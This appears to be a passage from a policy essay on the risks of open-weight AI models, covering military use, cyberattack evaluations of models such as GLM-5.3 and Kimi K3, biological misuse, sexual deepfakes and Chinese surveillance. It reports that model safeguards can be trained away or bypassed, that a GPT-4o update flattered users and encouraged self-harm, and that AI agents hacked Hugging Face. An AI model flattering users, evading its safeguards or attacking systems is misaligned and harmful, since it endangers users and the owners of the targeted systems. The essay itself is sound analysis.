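Keeping weights private has not stopped Chinese military researchers from using American AI either. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers had trained their own models on the outputs of closed systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). One PLA unit could not send classified work to an outside company's model, so it used GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on them to run inside military networks.

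This takes more effort than downloading a model. The researchers have to get past the developer's checks, and they end up with a smaller, more specialised copy. Closing a model therefore slows such an army somewhat, but does not guarantee that it won't get a copy.

### American and allied use

Within days of the ChatBIT story, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs at the time, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Clegg said Oracle was using Llama to help technicians find faults in aircraft faster, and Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024) reported that Meta was making the same offer in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

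Scale AI's project is the closest of these to combat. Lockheed Martin (2024), which builds fighter aircraft, described using Llama to write code, analyse data and improve business processes, as any large manufacturer might. This use may make the company more productive, but neither Meta nor Lockheed reported that it had changed the result of a military operation.

Open-weight models appeal to armed forces because they can run without a connection to the developer. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarises a WIRED report that OpenAI's new open models had drawn significant interest from the military and its contractors for secure, offline systems. In 2026, Palantir began offering Nvidia's Nemotron models to American government agencies on networks cut off from the outside. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* explains that the agencies can train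 the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Nvidia's examples are mostly civilian, such as food safety and highways.

The Pentagon has also added open models to its classified networks. In May 2026, it announced agreements with eight companies, including Reflection, a start-up that makes open models (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*), and Nvidia, whose agreement centres on Nemotron, according to TechSpot. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called open source "a new effort here at the department" and said that relying on any one supplier was irresponsible. He was referring to Anthropic, which had tried to limit what the military could do with its model.

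### Licences that forbid military use

Meta's licence for Llama banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The Chinese researchers used the model anyway, which Meta called unauthorised. Pomfret and Pang point out that a company has few ways to enforce such terms once it has published its model, and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concludes the same from the ChatBIT case.

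The ban did affect companies that obey contracts. Lockheed Martin had good reason to wait for Meta's permission because it has lawyers, assets that a court can seize and a reputation with its customers. The licence therefore held back military users that Meta was willing to serve, but not the ones it wanted to exclude.

People can also lose track of a ban as they modify a model and pass it on. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". The committee was worried about Chinese models in American software, but American models can also reach Chinese users this way. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen Nvidia chips planned to run a model it called DeepSeek-70B. DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further, so the laboratory probably planned to run an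 American model under a Chinese name.

Developers who want their model to count as open source can't ban military use, because the Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be allowed to use a system for any purpose. An army that worries about licences can choose a model with a permissive licence.

A closed developer can at least write limits into a contract, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses in the mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", refused the terms and designated the company a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic is fighting in court. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers.

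Even a closed developer may not know how an army uses its model. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used its AI in the raid, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic probably asked because it could not find out from its own records.

The Intercept (2026) obtained contract text in which the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's models. Both OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the text was only a draft and that they never agreed to the clause. With an open model, the military could fine-tune the refusals away itself and would not need such a clause.

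Openness removes a company's ability to say no, which is one possible check on a powerful state's military use of AI. People who trust the company more than the government will count this as a harm, and people who think elected governments should decide such matters may welcome it. The check was weak in either case, because the Pentagon replaced most of Anthropic's work within months, largely with closed models from Anthropic's competitors.

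### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has made the best-documented use of open AI in combat. A soldier normally steers a small attack drone by radio while watching its video. Close to the target, enemy jamming often breaks the connection and the drone misses. With AI guidance, the soldier picks a target, and the software tracks it and steers the drone the rest of the way. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that such systems can lock on to a target up to 2 kilometres away.

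Most of the algorithms behind this guidance come from free open-source models, according to Breaking Defense (2025), reporting research by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study. Ukrainian engineers skipped some of the slowest and most expensive work by starting from these models. They then retrained them on classified battle footage, sometimes for a single sector of the front and one type of drone. The finished models are small enough to run on cheap chips, and engineers can update them quickly as conditions change.

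Ukraine doesn't share what it has added to the free models it uses. According to Halldale, which covers military training, Ukraine's government has built one large military dataset with standard labels, and its developers encrypt the finished software so that Russia can't easily copy it from a captured drone. Openness helped Ukraine start sooner and spend less, but Russia can download the same models, so any Ukrainian lead has to come from Ukraine's own data and engineering.

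In 2024, Ukraine contracted for about 10,000 AI-guided drones out of nearly 2 million, or roughly 0.5%. They worked so well that the government planned to put AI guidance on about half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. The plan is fair evidence that the guidance helps, because a country at war with little money to spare is unlikely to plan such a large purchase otherwise. Hit rates with and without guidance, under similar jamming, would be stronger evidence.

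The often-quoted figure that drones cause 70% to 80% of casualties is poor evidence of AI's role, because War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, gives it for drones of every kind. Judging by the 2024 figures, soldiers must have steered almost all of them by hand. The AI-guided drones are not fully autonomous either. Developers told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that software handles particular tasks, such as tracking and the final approach, and that independent "killer robots" do not yet exist (Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*).

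In June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones that flew on ArduPilot, a nearly 20-year-old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists. The attack destroyed a third of Russia's long-range bombers, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. It involved hardly any AI, so it is better evidence about open software in general than about open AI models. Software was probably not the hardest part of the operation. Ukraine spent 18 months planning it in secret and reached targets almost 2,500 miles away, according to OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025).

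The attack also raises doubts about whether cheap weapons will make deterrence more stable. They let an invaded country strike back at a much stronger enemy, which might deter other governments from invading a neighbour. But the bombers were part of Russia's nuclear forces. A nuclear power that fears losing such forces to cheap drones might spread them out and guard them better, or it might be tempted to use them early in a crisis. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but one case is weak evidence of what other countries would do in a future crisis.

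### Terrorists and assassins

There is much less evidence about armed groups. OpenUK compares cheap drone technology with 3D-printed guns, one of which was allegedly used to kill the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson. The comparison shows how hard it is to control a weapon once people can make it from a downloaded file, but it is only an analogy, and the killing did not require AI.

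A group can already steer a drone by hand or program an ordinary autopilot to fly to fixed coordinates. AI guidance helps most where someone is jamming the radio link, which is common at the front in Ukraine and much less common in a city. The group would still need explosives, somewhere to practise unnoticed, and knowledge of where its target will be. A shortage of training data may protect the public less than hoped, because Bondar found that developers can now train useful models on very small datasets.

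If an armed group uses a downloaded model, the police have to notice the group without a developer's help, for instance when it buys explosives. Armed groups also don't publish tenders or research papers, so a lack of documented cases is less reassuring about them than it would be about an army.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that experts would have two years to write a text. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) presented the result as a delay, because Russia had blocked formal negotiations and the 128 countries would simply keep talking until 2028. Both descriptions are fair,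 since the experts now have a text to write but no government has promised to turn it into binding law.

Such rules could cover weapons that contain open software. For example, a ban on armies using drones that choose human targets by themselves would apply whether the drone's code was public or secret. Many countries have already agreed, under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to check that each new weapon is lawful, and they could apply the same check to a drone that runs an open model.

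Rules on the software itself would be much harder to write. A model that counts lorries for a traffic survey needs only some retraining to find lorries for a drone, and a hobbyist autopilot can also fly a drone to an air base. A rule broad enough to cover these would ban a lot of ordinary software. A narrower rule could cover code and datasets made specifically for targeting, which is close to the exception Bostrom allowed in 2017. But armies already keep those secret, so a ban on publishing them would change little.

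Inspectors would also have trouble checking compliance. They could download the original model, but they would need the army's cooperation to see the encrypted version on its drones. Armed groups would not sign the rules. By 2028, developers will have published two more years of models, and there will be no way to recall them by treaty.

### Signs that openness is making matters worse

Another paper about a fine-tuned military chatbot or another tender that names DeepSeek would add little to what is known. The PLA can turn to Chinese developers, and such papers and tenders describe plans more often than results.

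Wreckage would be better evidence. If investigators recovered the guidance software from a weapon and matched it to a published model, they would know that somebody had used the model in an attack. They would then have to ask whether the attacker could have managed without it. The United States or China usually could have, but an armed group, or a country with no AI industry and no willing supplier, might well not have. A few cases in which the attacker needed the model would be stronger evidence than a hundred tenders.

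Timing could help as well. Suppose a new open model could recognise targets on a cheap chip much better than anything available before, and within months several poorer armies began to hit far more of their targets under jamming. If armies that had not adopted the model showed no such change, its open release would be the likely cause of the improvement. Whether the release had also made the world more dangerous would depend on what those countries did next, in particular whether those that had kept the peace began to attack their neighbours or mostly used the drones to defend themselves.

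Researchers would need records of how many civilians died per strike and in total to judge the effect on civilians, but armies at war rarely share them.

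## Cyberattacks and other misuse of downloaded models

Bostrom mentions cyberattacks only in passing, but they have become the hardest test of his near-term argument. Unlike a drone attack, breaking into a computer network mostly takes software, which a model can write and run. The attacker can also stay anonymous in another country. Defenders need the same ability to find flaws so that they can fix them, so a developer can't easily release a model that helps them without also helping attackers.

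### Which safeguards disappear

A closed developer's filters, monitoring and account bans work only because every request passes through its computers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can supply filters with an open model, but nobody can make users run them.

The developer of a closed model can also correct mistakes. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with its open-weight gpt-oss, whose larger version had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight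 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, but xAI and Google can still block them.

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals because they are part of the weights, but users can train them away. Even if users leave them in place, the refusals may not cover much. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open model from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. Security staff also build exploits to test their own systems, so those tasks alone didn't show whether the user was an attacker, though the developer of a closed model could at least look at the customer's account.

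Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that in several biology experiments, this greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous topics. They consider it an open question whether it can work for hacking, because attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge. Researchers are also trying to build models that resist tampering, but a recent preprint found that no current method withstands every attempt, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

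### Measuring the added risk

The loss of these safeguards matters only if it gives attackers something they did not already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for working this out:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
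3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Some had shown that a model could do something harmful but did not examine whether a web search would have worked as well.

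They then considered the use of AI to find software flaws by attackers ranging from lone hackers to governments. These attackers already had free tools that search for flaws automatically, and they had a natural advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But companies protect their systems in layers, so one flaw rarely exposes everything, and many pay outsiders to report flaws.

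In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws they could exploit. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably spot the criminals among their own customers, because searching for flaws is usually legitimate work. They argued that defenders could use the same models and knew their own systems better than attackers did, and concluded that open models added little risk.

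In their last step, they explain that this conclusion depends on three assumptions: that defenders would keep better tools than attackers, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Tests since then have put all three in doubt.

The method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether to publish. The result also depends on the starting point for the comparison, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that people often struggle to agree on one. For example, an open model that matches a closed one adds a great deal for an attacker whom the closed developer would have turned away, even though the same capabilities already existed.

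### The lag as preparation time

Defenders have a head start if they can use the best closed models before attackers get equally capable open ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this head start in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which calls it "preparation time", or time for defenders to act before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards.

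The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

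The second kind of test required the model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

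The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker with thousands of possible targets may prefer about 70 runs with it to one run with Opus for the same money.

Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated ones, which had no staff defending them, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also had fewer simulations than short tasks, so it is less confident in the seven-month figure. It made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The study covers only hacking, and the lag in other fields, such as biology, could be quite different.

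Whether four or seven months is enough depends on how long repairs take. Suppose defenders need a month to find a flaw with the closed model, a month to write and test the fix, and three months to get most hospitals to install it. With a seven-month lag, they finish two months early. With a four-month lag, attackers have a month in which many hospitals are still exposed.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A comparable open model appeared less than five months after the announcement, and the software's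 owners may not have fixed all the flaws by then.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The first strong open model after AISI's study was Moonshot's Kimi K3. In a joint test by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in.

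One success in ten is still a concern because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. The absence of defenders in these tests matters a lot, since a real company might notice the first failure and block further attempts. With only ten attempts tested, the true success rate could also be well above or below 10%.

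Kimi K3 did worse at building exploits. The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a version of V8 that contains it, together with the fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The most powerful kind lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never built one, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

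GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Zhipu announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks. Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch, report that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

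Japan's AI safety institute later ran the same benchmark, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. At first GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 points out of 16, far below the older GLM-5.2. The testers then noticed that the model had submitted no code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks, so they changed how the test passed information to it and tried again.

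| Model | Access | Average score out of 16 | Flaws on which it reached the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 5.22 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |

The first test alone would have made GLM-5.3 look harmless. A low score can result from a poor setup, and attackers have as long as they like to find a better one. The whole run cost about $679, or less than $17 for each flaw the model tried to exploit.

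The Japanese institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from the high score. V8 ran without the browser's other layers of protection, so controlling it would not be enough to take over somebody's computer. The flaws were also public, and GLM-5.3 may have seen some of the solutions in training. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found that the model sometimes reproduced code from memory even when told not to. The score is therefore weaker evidence of whether the model could find new flaws, though known flaws still endanger everyone who has not yet installed the fix.

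Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, more than any other open model the company had tested. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate, slightly different test.

In Anthropic's own tests, published in September, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, specifies that the comparison was with the April preview, which helps explain why the gap looks smaller than in Zhipu's comparison with the newer Mythos 5. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated attacks but never got past those of the Claude models. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious people can do, though they add that it can also benefit defenders.

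Anthropic competes with open models, so it has a reason to present them as dangerous. It also chose the techniques that its own safeguards withstood. However, its findings on GLM-5.3's capabilities agree with those of people who don't have that interest. CAISI called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Zhipu has the opposite interest, yet its staff helped write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges that malicious users can strip out an open model's safety features and pass the result on to many others.

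The low estimate from 2024 therefore no longer holds for the fourth of the six steps. Criminals had free tools for finding flaws long before GLM-5.3, but building exploits with them took an expert. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on eight flaws, at about $85 per success. How much harm this does depends on the fifth step, which is how hard it is to defend against such exploits.

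### What defenders gain

A security team often can't send its work to an outside company, because that work includes its own source code, passwords and a list of its weak points. With an open model, the team can process all of this material on its own machines.

Closed models may refuse to help the victim of a cyberattack as well as the criminal. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, its questions set off the closed models' security filters, so it used the open GLM-5.2 instead. The Next Web reports that in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test.

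Developers of closed models can make exceptions for defenders they have vetted, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Small hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software may not know whom to ask, so this approach suits large software companies better.

Open models can find many real software flaws. Zhipu says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some had been there for about 40 years. Once a flaw is fixed, attackers can no longer use it, whichever model they have.

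The best results often come from the tools around the model. The security company Semgrep tested how well AI detects a common flaw that lets users open other people's records, scoring each system on the real flaws it found and the false alarms it raised. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives GLM-5.2's score as 39%, compared with 28% and 37% for two versions of Claude Code. Semgrep's own system, built for this kind of work, scored between 53% and 61%. Semgrep has a product to sell, but the result suggests that a defender with an average model and good tools can do better than one with only a good model.

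### Whether wide access favours defence

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. A ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's files and demands money, can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. Dario Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers as defenders.

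An example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each time someone runs a model on it, the model finds a random 60% of those that remain. The program's maintainers run the model once and fix 60 flaws. An attacker then runs the same model and finds about 24 of the other 40, and may need only one. But if the maintainers run it five times before the attacker starts, fixing what it finds each time, only about one flaw is left. Equal access favours whoever searches first and most often, and maintainers can usually search before they publish the program.

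The example leaves out the work after the search, when somebody has to write each fix and every user has to install it. Chrome updates itself on most people's computers within days. But an old hospital scanner may run software from a company that no longer exists, and an attacker with an open model can study that software for as long as it stays in use. Published fixes can also help attackers, because they show where the flaw was. ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 improved most on its predecessor, reproduces this situation.

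Zhang describes another difficulty for defenders. AI tools still make mistakes, and a company can't let an unreliable tool change the systems that keep its business running. An attacker who loses an hour to a bad suggestion can try another. Zhang also cites an early survey of experts in which many thought AI might favour attackers, at least in the short term.

Kapoor and colleagues gave a good reason to expect defenders to do better eventually. Defenders can watch their own systems from the inside, so they see more than any attacker, and they can analyse signs of an attack at machine speed. Finding the easy flaws in software also makes it permanently safer, but attacks can start before defenders have finished that work.

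The timing of a release may therefore matter more than the choice between open and closed. If a developer publishes a model's weights after defenders have used an equally good model for a year, attackers will find much less left to exploit. Zhipu gave selected security partners two weeks of early access. Fixing software across a country's hospitals takes months, so two weeks helps a few large software makers and hardly anyone else.

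### Attacks outside the laboratory

Few attacks with open-weight models have been documented, and most of the reports give little detail. Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent program can be open source while the model it uses is closed, so this isn't clear evidence against open weights. Japan's AI safety institute mentions a better example, where attackers broke into someone's cloud computing account and ran an open-weight model there.

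That case weakens the common reassurance that the danger from the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Tse and colleagues expect this because running such models takes expensive hardware and skill, but criminals who steal the computing power don't have to pay for it.

Having a capable model doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Criminals need time to build new models into their methods, just as companies do, and by early December 2026 GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about three months.

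Agents from a developer of closed models carried out the best-known AI break-in of 2026, at Hugging Face. Keeping weights private did not prevent it, and an open model helped Hugging Face recover. But the case is weak evidence about how criminals would use downloaded models, because nobody had downloaded the model behind the attack or asked the agents to carry it out.

The small number of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because when an attacker runs a model privately, the only record of its use is on the attacker's machine. Investigators are most likely to learn that AI was involved when an attacker leaves the model behind on a stolen account.

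### Biological misuse

The most informative biology test of an open model was OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI examined how well it would resist tampering and how much it could help with biological weapons. Zhang reports that the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting experiments. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

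OpenAI concluded that releasing the model could add some biological capability beyond what other open models offered, and released it. The comparison supports a marginal-risk argument that the release adds little risk because somebody who wanted such help could already get nearly as much elsewhere. A developer who judges each release this way can miss how small additions build up over many releases.

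Making a weapon also takes much more than good answers to questions. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for an attack. They suggested that steps other than finding information might be the main obstacle. But those studies used much weaker models, and being able to ask a model for help each time an experiment fails gives someone more than a search engine does. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, one of the newer open models, answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

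Deaths from a successful biological attack could far exceed the damage from ordinary hacking, and they would be irreversible. Precautions before release therefore matter most in biology. They also have a better chance of working there, because a model can be very useful for programming or translation without knowing much about dangerous viruses. However, Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to filter such knowledge out of gpt-oss did not work.

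### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images that show people naked or in sexual acts without their consent. The harm from them is already widespread. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to this case and found that open models added considerable risk.

People had made sexualised images of others with Photoshop for years, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women before the current models existed. Open image models made this abuse easier and more personal. Users can adapt them to depict a particular person, such as a classmate, and people with no technical skill can then use the adapted model. Developers of closed models can block these requests. The open models are small enough to run on a phone, so a shortage of hardware doesn't limit this misuse as it does other kinds. Casper and colleagues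 report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Defenders are also worse off here than in hacking. A software company can fix a flaw it finds, but a woman whose photographs are online has no flaw to fix, so being able to download the same model does not help her.

An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which make clothed people appear naked, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Such a ban can drive out companies that sell these apps openly, and many of the people who make such images could not make them without an app. It does much less to stop someone who already has a modified model on a laptop.

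Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop general image models from spreading, but feasible to act against versions adapted for sexual abuse and against the websites and social networks that distribute the images. A victim may then get an image removed from the large platforms, but copies can still circulate in private messages and on sites that ignore removal requests.

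## Surveillance, censorship and social control

Social control means using AI to watch, sort, persuade or silence people on behalf of those in power. Unlike criminal hackers, a government that uses AI this way may also write the law. A ban on mass surveillance then works only if courts, journalists or voters can make the government obey it.

Bostrom worried that face recognition, analysis of the mood of messages, and data mining could help governments find dissidents or discriminate against groups they dislike. But he also hoped that better surveillance would reduce crime, terrorism and "social free-riding" (enjoying what others pay for without contributing).

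### How governments use AI to control people

Most of the detailed evidence comes from China, where officials describe their systems in tenders, newspapers and social media posts. According to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, police traced some people who protested against Covid lockdowns in 2022 and warned them at home, even though they had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Police could trace masked protesters because they had spent years linking face recognition cameras to phone trackers and biometric databases.

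AI now does much of the censorship on Chinese platforms and deletes banned posts within seconds. Ryan and colleagues found from more than 100 job advertisements that companies still employ people to judge satire and coded language. Chinese law makes each platform censor its own users, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller companies, which can then comply at lower cost.

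Other systems are meant to predict trouble. In 2023, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district sought bids for software that detects crowds gathering and raises an alarm. Shanghai's prosecutors have a system that estimates how dangerous a suspect is to society. Two academics with access to it found that decisions on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. The prison service in Fujian province said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to make predictions from prisoners' communications, family background and risk assessments.

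The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, paid for the report, but many of its claims come from Chinese officials and suppliers. Ryan and colleagues warn that these officials and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate, so some of the systems may not work as described.

### Crime, terrorism and free-riding

Some of the benefits Bostrom hoped for are real. A Chinese police newspaper reported that a system in Hangzhou recognised a fugitive on the street and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. But such cameras can also be used to find protesters. Pudong's "City Brain", which had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021, tracks everything from emergency calls to waste disposal violations and shares video with the police. The tender for crowd alarms didn't specify which gatherings should set one off, so the alarms could be used to stop demonstrations as well as to prevent crushes.

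The government also decides what counts as an offence. Chinese researchers wrote a set of test questions for the country's AI safety standard and classed "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. If a government treats peaceful protest as a crime, suppressing protest reduces crime as that government defines it, so the same act produces both the benefit and the harm that Bostrom describes.

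Even a well-meaning government would struggle to predict terrorism, because terrorists are so rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning violence, and a system flags 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be dangerous. The list may still help police who use it as a starting point for an investigation. But in Xinjiang, where China has carried out mass surveillance and arrests of Uyghurs, early software wrongly classified some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow its classifications without question.

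A defendant in China has little chance of correcting such a mistake. Prosecutors reported only 418 acquittals in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7%. Defence lawyers in Shanghai can't see the data or the models behind the recommendations. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the city's newer case-handling model must explain why and fill in an approval form.

Democracies have made such mistakes too, including while trying to stop free-riding. Ryan and colleagues cite automated welfare assessments that led to wrongful debt recovery and predictive policing that led to racial profiling. They think the crucial difference is intent, since the harm in democracies usually comes from neglect. But whether a court will cancel a false bill matters more to the person who receives it.

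### Police purchases and protest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether face recognition reduces unrest. They used a database of news reports from around the world to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost three million Chinese government contracts for purchases from face recognition companies. After unrest in a prefecture (a region usually centred on a city), its police bought more face recognition software in the next quarter, and also more cameras.

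It was harder to find out whether the software reduced unrest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes unrest. To get around this, the researchers used local weather, such as rain and thunder, which helped to predict whether a prefecture would have unrest when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Police purchases don't change the weather, so the researchers could check whether the same conditions led to less unrest where police already had more AI.

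In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, a fairly large but not extreme difference, the effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller. With an equal increase in AI and cameras combined, it was about half as large. If the weather would normally bring eight extra incidents, that means about six with more AI, and about four with more AI and cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect richer or better-run local governments.

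The estimate is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis the data fit anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The count of unrest also depends on news reports, and police who are good at stopping protests may also be good at keeping them out of the news. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less politically sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

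They also found that repression helped the industry. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including software for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. They use the term "AI-tocracy" for a system in which AI strengthens a regime and the regime's spending improves AI.

Here too, the harm Bostrom describes may be much larger than the benefit he pairs with it. Less street crime is a real gain, but a regime that its people can no longer remove might last for generations. No regime is known to have reached that point, and Beraja and colleagues don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

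Open models played little part in this. The contracts end in 2019, before chatbots, and police bought the software from Chinese companies.

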